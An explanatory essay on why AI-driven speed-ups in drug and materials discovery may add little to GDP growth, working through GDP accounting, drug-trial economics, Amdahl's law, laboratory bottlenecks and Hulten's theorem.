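# Why AI breakthroughs in drugs and materials may barely move GDP growth

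## What GDP growth measures and why AI forecasts use it

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. Real GDP is that total adjusted for price changes, so it rises only when the country produces more or better goods and services. Its growth rate is the usual measure of how fast an economy is expanding, and economists often express their forecasts of artificial intelligence's effects as a change in that rate.

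AI already helps chemists and biologists look for new drugs and materials, and it may eventually make that search many times faster, but national output won't necessarily grow much faster as a result. Someone has to turn each discovery into a product, the product has to sell or make an industry more productive, and that industry is only one of many. People may also gain a great deal that isn't counted as output, such as extra years of life. The questions are how AI could greatly speed up discovery in a few fields while barely changing the economy's growth rate, and whether that rate is then a sensible measure of how much AI has changed people's lives.

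### An economy with two industries

Imagine a country whose only businesses are a mill and a bakery. In a year the mill makes 60 sacks of flour at $1 a sack. It sells 20 sacks to households and 40 to the bakery, which turns them into 40 trays of bread at $2 a tray. Total sales come to $140, but GDP is $100, because the price of the bread already includes the $40 of flour the bakery bought, and counting that flour separately would count it twice.

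A statistician can get to $100 by adding the $20 that final buyers spend on flour to the $80 they spend on bread. She can also get there by adding up each industry's value added, which is its sales minus what it bought from other firms. The mill bought nothing, so its value added is its $60 in sales. The bakery sold $80 of bread and bought $40 of flour, so its value added is $40.

If both prices then rise by 5% while the mill and the bakery make the same amounts as before, GDP in current dollars rises to $105 and real GDP stays at $100. The gap can be large in practice. For the third quarter of 2026, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis reported growth of 6.2% in current dollars and 4.3% in real terms, both at annual rates, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*.

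Labour productivity is real output per hour of work. If a country's workers produce $100 of real output in 50 hours, their labour productivity is $2 an hour. US labour productivity outside farming has grown by about 2.2% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), says productivity growth "essentially sets the speed limit" on material living standards.

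Output per hour can go up simply because workers have more machines, though, and economists want to separate that from doing more with the same machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Suppose real GDP in the bread economy rises by 4% in a year in which hours stay the same and the stock of machinery grows by 5%, and suppose wages take 60% of income and the owners of the machinery take 40%. The usual method weights the growth of each input by its share of income and subtracts:

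TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

= 4% − (0.6 × 0%) − (0.4 × 5%) = 2%

Half of the gain came from extra machinery. The other 2% is a residual, which might reflect a better yeast or a better shift rota but also includes any errors in measuring the rest. The American split is similar to this invented one. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from a research group that studies AI trends, cites official estimates that labour productivity grew 1.9% a year and TFP 0.8% a year between 1988 and 2022, with additional capital per worker explaining about half of the growth in labour productivity.

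### Adding up unlike goods

Real GDP combines goods and services as different as haircuts and aircraft by valuing them at their prices. Relative prices change from year to year, so statisticians must choose which year's prices to use. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating Methods* (2023) gives an example in which people buy 10 apples at $0.20 and 30 oranges at $0.10 in the first year, then 20 apples at $0.25 and 20 oranges at $0.20 in the second. The total rises from $5 to $6, or 20%, at first-year prices, and from $8.50 to $9, or about 6%, at second-year prices. The Bureau's formula takes the geometric mean of the two ratios, √(1.20 × 1.059) ≈ 1.127, which makes real growth 12.7%. Statisticians do this for each pair of neighbouring years and multiply the results together, a method called chain-weighting. Each good therefore counts roughly in proportion to what buyers currently spend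 on it. In the example, apples took 40% of first-year spending and their quantity doubled, while oranges took 60% and their quantity fell by a third, so growth at first-year prices is 0.4 × 100% − 0.6 × 33.3% = 20%. Weights from one fixed year would become outdated. The Bureau points out that what defence equipment cost in the 2000s is a poor guide to real defence spending in the 1940s. With up-to-date weights, when a good's price collapses and its share of spending shrinks, further growth in its quantity adds less to real GDP growth.

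### A higher level or a faster rate

Much of the confusion about AI and growth comes from mixing up a higher level of GDP with a lasting rise in its growth rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) uses software as an example. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and he estimates that an infinite supply of it would make the country just 2% richer. If that gain arrived evenly over ten years, growth would be about 0.2 percentage points higher in each of those years. Growth would then return to its old rate, though the country would stay 2% richer than it would otherwise have been.

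In another country, by contrast, growth rises by 0.2 percentage points and stays there. Nobody could tell the two apart for the first decade. Each economy starts at 100 in the table.

| Year | Steady 2% growth | One-time 2% gain, spread over ten years | 2.2% growth for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 124.3 | 124.3 |
| 20 | 148.6 | 151.6 | 154.5 |
| 50 | 269.2 | 274.5 | 296.9 |

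After fifty years the one-time gain is still worth 2%, and the faster rate is worth 10%.

Forecasts of AI's effects may give either a change in the level of output or a change in its growth rate, sometimes without a label. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts several of them into growth paths for the world economy. A forecast of 7% more output over ten years adds 0.68 percentage points a year to a 2.07% growth trend, and growth returns to 2.07% in 2036. In the most extreme path, growth reaches 30% a year in 2028 and does not return to trend.

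A single new drug is a one-time gain, but a tool that speeds up drug discovery year after year may not be. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) sorts inventions into three types, using the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope as examples. Electric light raised productivity growth while people were installing it, but the effect faded once everyone had it. The dynamo affected growth for longer because it kept prompting further inventions and new ways of organising factories. The microscope made research itself more productive, which can also have a long-lived effect. AI for drug discovery looks like a microscope. If it keeps new drugs arriving faster, productivity in the drug industry can grow faster for as long as that continues. Whether the effect is noticeable in the national figures depends on how much of the economy those drugs reach.

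### Two percent a year since 1870

US output per person has grown at close to 2% a year for about 150 years. *The Facts of Economic Growth*, an earlier survey by Jones, puts it at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, adjusted for inflation, a nearly 17-fold rise. The Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, estimates the growth rate at about 1.9% a year. At 2% a year, income doubles every 35 years.

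The 2% figure is for output per person. Total real GDP has grown faster because the population has grown too, averaging 3.1% growth since 1947 according to James Hamilton in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). The 2% is also an average over many decades, and you can learn very little about it from a single quarter. According to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), growth at an annual rate was 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the next, 0.2% at the end of that year and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated that last figure at 3.4%. The revision was more than four times the size of the 0.2-point boost in the software example, so a boost that small would not be noticeable in quarterly data.

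The strong 2026 figure also isn't much evidence about discovery. Companies have been spending heavily on AI equipment, and a data centre counts towards GDP as investment when it is built, whatever anyone later discovers with it. Even this spending adds less to GDP than its size suggests because, as Hamilton notes, much of the equipment was imported, and imports don't count as domestic output.

The long record is striking because growth stayed at about 2% a year through so much technological change. Edison was only starting his experiments with electric lighting in the 1870s, and electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor, personal computers and the internet all came afterwards. Timothy Taylor, who writes the Conversable Economist blog and is managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, asks what a person in 1970 would have predicted on hearing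 that computing power was about to become 100 million times cheaper. That person probably wouldn't have predicted another half-century of 2% growth.

Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing as older sources of improvement ran out. On that view, which he calls the pessimistic reading, AI may be the latest great idea that keeps growth at 2% for a while longer. Nobody can rerun the twentieth century without electricity to check this, and the record covers only one country, so the straight line is weak evidence about how much any one technology contributed. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that a technology can be enormously important and spread through the whole economy without visibly changing the growth rate.

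The record doesn't rule out a break either. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people to do the others, including most of the inventing. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate if machines can do every task a human can. He expects the acceleration to come slowly because total output is limited by weak links, which are tasks that improve slowly and that the rest of the work depends on.

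### Why forecasters use growth rates

That long, steady record is one reason AI forecasts are often given as growth rates. Anyone can compare a forecast of 10% a year with 150 years of 2% growth. GDP also covers every industry in one unit, so people who expect very different effects from AI can at least state their disagreement as a number.

Economists disagree widely about how much AI could raise growth. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.55% and GDP by at most 0.90% over ten years, with Jones, who has worked through a case in which AI takes over part of the work of innovation and the economy grows at perhaps 10% a year. They note that Jones offers this as a thought experiment, not a prediction. Acemoglu's 0.90% is the total rise in the level of output over the decade, or about 0.09 percentage points a year, so comparing it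 directly with Jones's annual 10% understates the gap between them.

People who expect growth to accelerate disagree about how much. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a Bayesian Investor blog post about Jones's work, notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, and forecasts at least 30% by then. The post attributes the gap to disagreement about how much weak links will hold the economy back, which it traces to disagreement about how general AI will be.

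Some people go further and define transformative AI by a growth-based milestone, under which it has arrived once economic growth passes a set rate. This is convenient because official statisticians already publish growth rates, but those rates may miss a lot of what people care about. Taylor suggests that gains such as better health from AI-based research could matter more for human well-being than any effect AI has on total growth.

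### One research task, or work in general

These forecasts depend more on how general the AI is than on how clever it is. A narrow scientific tool speeds up one kind of research task but does not replace workers in general. The standard example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Finding one protein's structure used to take months or years of expensive laboratory experiments. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* recounts that in July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins in a free public database. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding*, such tools suit problems that hold up a whole field, have a very large number of possible answers, and have enough data to train a model on.

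General automation means AI that can do most of the work people now get paid for, in offices and shops as well as laboratories. Whether AI is a narrow tool or part of general automation depends more on how it is used than on the model. A general-purpose language model is a narrow tool when it only helps chemists choose which molecule to test next, but it is part of much broader automation when it answers customers' calls and does companies' accounts.

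AI industry leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind have stressed research as the way AI will do the most good. Epoch AI disputes that most of AI's economic value will come from research. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research and development labour, so an AI that can do ordinary work has far more work to take on. Epoch AI also estimates that private and public research together account for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. That share is debatable because the benefits of research spread to people who never paid for it and are hard to trace, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the data may understate them.

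Even so, Epoch AI accepts that a technology able to automate research entirely would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. A tool like AlphaFold 2 falls far short of that. The essay lists 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judges that only six, such as writing papers and grant applications, can be done with abstract reasoning alone. These labels are guesses, and AI agents that operate software well would change some of them. But the list also includes physical work, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl likewise treat AI as a better way to search through possible combinations, with human judgment still indispensable where data are sparse. Such a tool helps a scientist find a promising molecule sooner, but the scientist still has to test whether it works.

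## From faster discovery to new drugs and materials

A promising molecule is years away from being a medicine. A company has to show that it is safe and that it works, then persuade a regulator to approve it and doctors to prescribe it, and most molecules fail along the way. AI mainly speeds up the early steps, so the benefit depends on how much of the total time and cost those steps account for.

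### How a molecule becomes a medicine

Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein that researchers believe plays a part in a disease. Chemists screen large collections of compounds for "hits", which have some effect on the target, and choose the most promising as a "lead". They repeatedly adjust the lead's structure until it is potent and the body absorbs it properly. Researchers then test the drug in animals to catch dangerous effects before any person takes it.

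Phase 1 trials test the drug in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to check its safety and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 usually involves up to a few hundred patients and is the first serious test of whether the drug works against the disease. In Phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the new drug or a comparison, such as a placebo or the existing treatment. The company then submits the results from all three phases to a regulator.

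In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly used records from large drug companies to estimate the time, cost and failure rate of each stage. Their figures start once a company has chosen its target.

| Stage | Time (years) | Share that pass | Cost per attempt | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hits | 1 | 80% | $1m | $24m |
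| Hits to lead | 1.5 | 75% | $2.5m | $49m |
| Improving the lead | 2 | 85% | $10m | $146m |
| Animal tests | 1 | 69% | $5m | $62m |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% | $15m | $128m |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% | $40m | $185m |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% | $150m | $235m |
| Approval | 1.5 | 91% | $40m | $44m |
| Total | 13.5 | | | $873m |

The last column includes the cost of failures. About 12% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market (0.54 × 0.34 × 0.70 × 0.91, the success rates from Phase 1 onwards), so each approved drug has to cover the cost of eight or nine Phase 1 trials. These numbers are old, but the odds don't seem to have improved since. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry body, found that in trials from 2011 to 2020, only 29% of drugs that reached Phase 2 got through it, and 7.9% of those entering Phase 1 went on to approval.

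Drugs fail most often in Phase 2 because that is when companies find out whether they picked the right target. A molecule can hit its target protein perfectly and still do nothing for the patient if that protein doesn't matter much to the disease.

Approval doesn't guarantee that patients get the drug, either. Sofosbuvir, which US regulators approved in December 2013, cures more than 90% of hepatitis C patients when they take it with other antivirals. A standard course cost $84,000, and many state Medicaid programmes, which insure Americans on low incomes, at first paid for it only when a patient's liver was badly damaged.

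### What a tenfold speed-up is worth

Suppose AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about parallel computing in 1967.

A drug programme might take twelve years, with four years of laboratory and animal work and eight years of trials and review. If AI makes the first four years of work ten times faster, that work takes 0.4 years, but trials and review still take eight, so the total falls to 8.4 years. In the formula, p is 1/3 and s is 10, which gives a total speed-up of 1.43. Even this is generous, because it assumes that animal tests speed up as much as the computer work.

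Further improvements in AI hardly help. If the early work went a hundred times faster, the programme would take 8.04 years, and if it took no time at all, the programme would still take eight. Without shortening the trials, AI can make the programme at most 1.5 times faster.

Shorter programmes also don't necessarily produce more drugs each year. If every programme becomes 3.6 years shorter, drugs already on the way arrive 3.6 years sooner, but after that the number arriving each year depends on how many candidates companies can afford to test and how many of them work. In the table, the four early stages account for $281 million of the $873 million total. Making them ten times cheaper would cut the total to about $620 million, so as a rough estimate, the same budget would produce 41% more drugs. US regulators approve around 50 new drugs in a typical year, so this would add about 20.

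The gain would be somewhat larger, though still nowhere near tenfold, if the calculation included the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Companies spend the early money years before they sell anything, so including that return raises the early stages' share of the total cost from 32% to 46% in Paul and colleagues' figures.

### AI-designed drugs so far

AI has made real progress with molecules. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which the company's models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is how many modern drugs work. This has traditionally taken a specialist weeks or months per target. The models succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of their individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins.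 That physical check still takes weeks, however good the software is, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

There is less evidence from human trials. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase 1, far above the usual rate of about half. In Phase 2 the rate was about 40%, close to the historical average. This pattern makes sense if AI has become good at designing molecules that behave well in the body, which Phase 1 tests, but not much better at identifying which proteins cause disease. But only ten molecules had finished Phase 2, four of them successfully, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

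Rentosertib, a treatment for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the drug that best fits the hopes for AI. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, and got from target to molecule in about 18 months. In a 12-week Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but the patients were split across four groups, so fewer than 20 took the highest dose, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that kills over years.

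Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has gone further. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with software from Schrödinger, and its new owner, Takeda, reported success in two Phase 3 trials in December 2025. Whether it counts as an AI drug is debatable, since Schrödinger's software relies heavily on simulating physics. It also acts on the same protein as deucravacitinib, a pill that US regulators approved in 2022, so patients benefit only to the extent that zasocitinib is better than the existing pill.

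Other candidates have failed in clinical trials, as drug candidates often do. Exscientia and Sumitomo announced in 2020 that their drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder was the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials, but dropped it after Phase 1. BenevolentAI's eczema cream failed in Phase 2 in 2023. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch.

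AI also seems to help some companies more than others. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews earlier research on drug companies and reports that AI speeds up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty and for firms that know the field well enough to reject false positives. Very novel drugs have few precedents for a model to learn from.

### Could AI speed up the trials as well?

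The calculations above assume that trials and review will still take eight years, which could be wrong. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that trials are slow largely because they test drugs that barely work. Statistics supports his argument, since the number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. If AI finds much better drugs, trials could shrink even if no one reforms them.

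The pandemic also showed that development can move much faster than usual. Pfizer and BioNTech began a late-stage trial of their Covid vaccine in July 2020 and had emergency authorisation in the United States by December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But governments were ready to pay for factories before the trial results, and tens of thousands of people volunteered. Infections were also so common that the difference between vaccine and placebo showed up within months. A trial of a drug to slow Alzheimer's has to wait for the disease to progress, however quickly it recruits patients.

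AI can already save time in recruiting patients for clinical trials. A team at the US National Institutes of Health built TrialGPT, which matches patients to suitable trials, and reported in 2024 that it cut the time staff spent on screening by 43%. Screening is only part of recruitment, though. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that finding participants for a clinical study takes years, and longer when researchers need people with rare characteristics. He adds that a biomedical grant takes 12 to 18 months to arrive even when the application succeeds.

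Raising the success rate looks more promising than shortening each trial. If 50% of drugs passed Phase 2 instead of 34%, and nothing else in Paul and colleagues' table changed, the cost of each approved drug would fall from $873 million to about $683 million. That is a 22% saving, compared with 29% from making all laboratory and animal work ten times cheaper.

There is good evidence that choosing better targets can do this. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics supported the link between target and disease. AI systems that sift genetic and medical records could find more such links. But there has not yet been a Phase 2 success rate well above normal across many drugs, which would be a clear sign that they have done so. Jayatunga and colleagues estimate that if the early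 rates hold up and the Phase 3 success rate stays the same, the share of drugs that get from Phase 1 to approval would roughly double, from 5–10% to 9–18%. Most of that improvement comes from Phase 1.

If AI halved the eight years of trials and review as well as speeding up the early work tenfold, the twelve-year programme would take 4.4 years, a 2.7-fold speed-up. Most of the extra gain would come from the trials.

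### From a predicted crystal to a factory

New materials don't need trials on patients, but they also take a long time to get from discovery to use. After a computer predicts that an arrangement of atoms would be stable, somebody still has to make a sample, find a way to produce the material by the tonne at a reasonable price, and prove that it will last in a battery or a jet engine. In 2011 the US government's Materials Genome Initiative put the typical time from first research to first use at 10 to 20 years.

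Prediction of new materials has improved greatly. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and picked out 380,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures by then. This shows that the predictions can be right, but not whether the materials are useful.

Making the samples has proved harder to automate. Researchers at Berkeley reported in the same year that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. The robots mixed and heated the powders quickly enough, but the automated analysis misidentified the products.

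Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory got a little closer to a product with a search that used AI to narrow 32 million candidate battery materials to 18. The laboratory made one of them and built it into a small working battery. By the end of 2025, neither GNoME nor this search had led to a material in volume production. MIT has disowned a 2024 preprint that claimed large gains from AI in a materials laboratory, so its numbers can't be used as evidence.

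Scale-up and certification take so long because they test what a small sample can't show. An impurity that doesn't matter in a gram of powder may ruin a tonne of it, and an aircraft manufacturer will want strength measurements from many separate production batches before it trusts a new alloy. If prediction and first synthesis take three years out of fifteen, making them ten times faster shortens the whole process to 12.3 years, which is only 1.22 times as fast.

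### Why laboratory fields gain less

The same reasoning applies within the research stage, because much of research is physical work too. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much more research each field could produce with AI on the same budget. The first column of figures below assumes that every scientist makes full use of today's AI.

| Field | Today's AI, used fully | AI does most non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
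|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | about 7 times | 15–16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | about 8 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2–3 times | 3–4 times |

Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) stresses that these numbers come from a model and that nobody has observed such gains. The numbers also don't fully account for laboratories' heavy spending on equipment and materials, or for the quality of the ideas scientists test.

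The ceiling of about 16 comes from simple assumptions about cost. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the study, Anthropic assumes that a researcher costs $95 an hour, that an AI agent costs $30 an hour, and that the agent needs 0.2 hours to do an hour of a person's work. $6 of AI therefore replaces $95 of labour, so if AI could do everything, the same money would buy about 16 times as much research. If AI became half as expensive, the ceiling would double.

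Chemistry and biology stay far below it because researchers in these fields spend around 40% of their hours on hands-on work, compared with about 4% in most other fields. Hands-on work isn't the only obstacle. Art and history need very little of it but still gain only modestly from today's AI, because they depend on interpretation, which is hard to check automatically and therefore hard to train a model on.

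If people still do 40% of the work and the other 60% becomes sixteen times cheaper, the partial speed-up formula gives 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/16), or about 2.3. Anthropic's estimate for chemistry is higher, at three to four. The formula treats every step as essential in fixed proportions, so extra analysis can never make up for scarce lab time. In practice it sometimes can, because a chemist with plenty of cheap computation can choose experiments more carefully and run fewer of them.

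Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds this flexibility into a model. He is an economist at Northwestern University, not the Charles Jones who studies long-run growth. Three things matter in his model: the share of research tasks that AI can do, how good and cheap it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Call the share γ and AI's cost advantage over people C. A number θ, always below zero, measures the bottlenecks, and the more negative it is, the harder it is for progress on one task to make up for slowness on another. Compared with a laboratory that uses only human labour, progress on the same budget then speeds up by:

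[γ × C^(−a) + (1 − γ)]^(−1/a), where a = θ/(θ − 1)

When θ is extremely negative, a equals 1 and this becomes the formula from the drug example. When θ is −1, a is one half. A share of 60% and a cost advantage of 16 then give 1 / (0.6/4 + 0.4)², or about 3.3, which is within Anthropic's range for laboratory fields. So the forecast for chemistry depends heavily on how far thinking can substitute for experiments, and nobody has measured that well.

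Jones also calculates how much a slightly better AI speeds up research. If machines account for 30% of a laboratory's spending, making them 10% more productive speeds up its progress by about 3%. As the machines improve, their share of spending falls, because the laboratory spends more of its money on work they can't do. Each further improvement in AI then speeds up progress less, unless AI also learns to do more of the tasks.

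Epoch AI's list of a medical scientist's tasks shows the obstacles to turning faster discovery into new drugs. Each task has a score out of 100 for its importance to the job, taken from a US government survey of occupations. These are the five most important tasks and two lower-ranked ones.

| Importance | Task | Abstract reasoning enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handling toxic materials safely | No |
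| 91 | Evaluating the effects of drugs, gases and microorganisms | No |
| 87 | Planning and directing studies of disease | No |
| 87 | Preparing and analysing tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardising doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes |
| 75 | Writing journal articles | Yes |
| 70 | Operating microscopes, spectrometers and similar equipment | No |

Just one of the top five tasks requires only abstract reasoning. AI agents have become much better at long projects since Epoch AI made the list, so the "No" for planning a study may be out of date. The "No" for bench work still applies, though statisticians do almost none of it.

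Surveys suggest that scientists are already running into this limit. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind helped lead one such study, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), with researchers at Google, MIT and other institutions. More than 600 scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking AI output. If hypotheses are already waiting to be tested, generating them faster mostly adds to the backlog.

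EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that gathering data takes up 28.6% of researchers' time but only 11.5% of research sessions on Claude, partly because so much of the work is physical. The 528 scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked data gathering second in importance to their results, behind coming up with ideas. Most were active AI users in the life and health sciences, so they don't represent researchers as a whole.

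In a survey by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), reported in *Science at the Frontier*, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because research tasks would get done faster. All of them had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for academics, so their optimism is unsurprising. They may well be right about discovery, but finishing tasks faster can increase the number of papers more than the number of useful products. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5%.

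Even Anthropic's most optimistic scenario for chemistry and biology, a fourfold increase in research output, falls short of the tenfold speed-up in the drug example. If speed increased as much as output, the four early years would shrink to one, and the drug would reach the market in nine years instead of twelve.

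## How an industry's size limits its effect on total output

If AI gets past these obstacles and doubles drug companies' productivity, the gain to a country's total output depends mainly on the drug industry's share of its economy. Economists estimate this gain with a simple formula, which some of the best-known forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy also use.

### Hulten's theorem

Industries buy from one another, so it isn't obvious how to add up their productivity gains. When mills get better at making flour, bakers benefit as well. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved that one set of weights takes care of this. In the notation of Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, his theorem is:

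d log Y = Σ λi · d log Ai

- Y is real GDP, assuming that the country's total labour and capital stay the same.
- Ai is TFP in industry i, counting materials as an input along with labour and capital.
- λi is the industry's sales share, or Domar weight: its total sales, including sales to other industries, divided by GDP. The economist Evsey Domar proposed these weights in 1961.
- "d log" means a small proportional change, so if Ai goes from 100 to 101, d log Ai is about 1%. Σ means adding up over all industries.

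If an industry's sales equal 2% of GDP and it becomes 1% more productive, GDP rises by 0.02%. Baqaee (2025) explains in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* that, for a small change in a perfectly competitive economy, this result doesn't depend on other factors, such as how easily buyers can switch to something else or how quickly workers can change jobs.

### Why the weight is sales

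The mill and the bakery show where the formula comes from. The mill sells 60 sacks of flour at $1 each, 40 of them to the bakery, and the bakery sells 40 trays of bread at $2 each. GDP in their economy is $100, which is the $80 of bread plus the $20 of flour that doesn't go to the bakery.

Suppose the mill finds a way to get 1% more flour from the same work, which is 0.6 of a sack. Households buy flour until one more sack is worth $1 to them. The bakery can turn another sack into a $2 tray of bread, but the baking takes $1 of labour, and in a competitive economy that labour was already producing $1 of something else. So an extra sack is worth $1 to the bakery as well. Whoever gets the extra flour, it adds $0.60 to a GDP of $100. That 0.6% gain equals the mill's sales as a share of GDP times 1%.

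The mill could instead make the same amount of flour with slightly less labour and let some workers go to the bakery. The gain would still be about $0.60, because labour costing $0.60 produces $0.60 of value wherever it goes. In an efficient economy, every worker and every sack is already as valuable in one use as in another, so moving a few of them gains nothing further. Baqaee and Farhi use the same reasoning to prove the theorem. A competitive economy produces what an ideal planner would choose, with prices equal to what one more unit of each good is worth. By the envelope theorem, a small improvement to the planner's best arrangement is worth its direct effect, and rearranging afterwards adds only a much smaller amount.

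If the bakery gets 1% more bread from the same flour and labour, it bakes 0.4 more trays, worth $0.80. This matches its sales share of 0.8. A weight based on its value added of $40 would give only $0.40, half the actual gain. The weight has to cover flour as well as labour because the bakery gets more out of both.

The two sales shares add up to 1.4, so if both businesses improve by 1%, GDP rises by 1.4%. The rise is more than 1% because both improvements increase bread output. The bakery spends as much on flour as on labour, so 1% more flour lets it bake about 0.5% more bread, and better baking adds another 1%. Together these add $1.20 to the $80 of bread, and households also get $0.20 more flour.

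Hulten describes this as magnification, because a gain in one industry makes more materials available to others. Syrquin calls the effect "more illusory than real" in *Growth accounting with intermediate inputs and the transmission of technical change* (1987), because it depends on how you measure an industry's productivity. An extra $0.80 is 1% of the bakery's sales but 2% of its value added. If you count it as a 2% gain and weight it by the bakery's 40% share of total value added, you get the same 0.8%, using weights that always sum to one across industries.

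Either method works if the productivity measure and the industry's weight both follow it. American chemical companies, including drug makers, sold $363 billion of products outside their own industry in 1999, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Chemical Products*. Their value added was $189 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series. Measuring productivity one way and taking the weight from the other would therefore make the estimated effect on total output wrong by a factor of about two.

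### Patents and other problems

The theorem assumes perfect competition, in which nobody can move the market price and every good sells for what one more unit costs to make. Patented drugs are far from meeting these conditions. Andrew Hill and colleagues estimated in 2014 that factories could make a course of sofosbuvir, the $84,000 hepatitis C cure, for between $68 and $136. Much of the gap pays for research, so it isn't all excess profit, but the theorem still requires the price to equal the cost of treating one more patient.

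The estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose an economy has a GDP of $100 and drug sales of $2, and the labour and materials used to make the drugs cost $0.50. If drug factories become 1% more productive, the theorem gives a gain of $0.02.

- If the companies make the same number of pills as before, they save 1% of $0.50, and the gain is $0.005.
- If they use the same labour and materials to make 1% more pills, and buyers value those pills at the full price, the gain is $0.02.
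- If they cut prices a little and sell 3% more, buyers get $0.06 of extra drugs. The factories need 2% more labour and materials, which costs the rest of the economy $0.01, so the gain is $0.05.

So the formula's estimate could be four times too high or less than half the true effect, depending on whether more patients get the drug. Insurance makes the estimate even less reliable, because patients seldom pay the full price themselves and what an insurer pays is a poor guide to what a treatment is worth to them. Still, even in the most favourable of these cases, a 2% industry has only the effect on total output that the formula gives for a 5% industry, far less than it gives for half the economy.

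The theorem is also only a first approximation, accurate for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity generation. Each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the formula gives them equal importance, but a large cut in the electricity supply would do much more damage than an equally large cut at Walmart, because shoppers could go to another shop. The weight can also change, as it did for oil, whose sales rose from about 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980 as supply shocks pushed up the price. The oil shocks reduced world output by 0.23% when calculated with the original weight, and by 0.61% when the change in weight is included. When a good becomes cheaper, its weight often shrinks.

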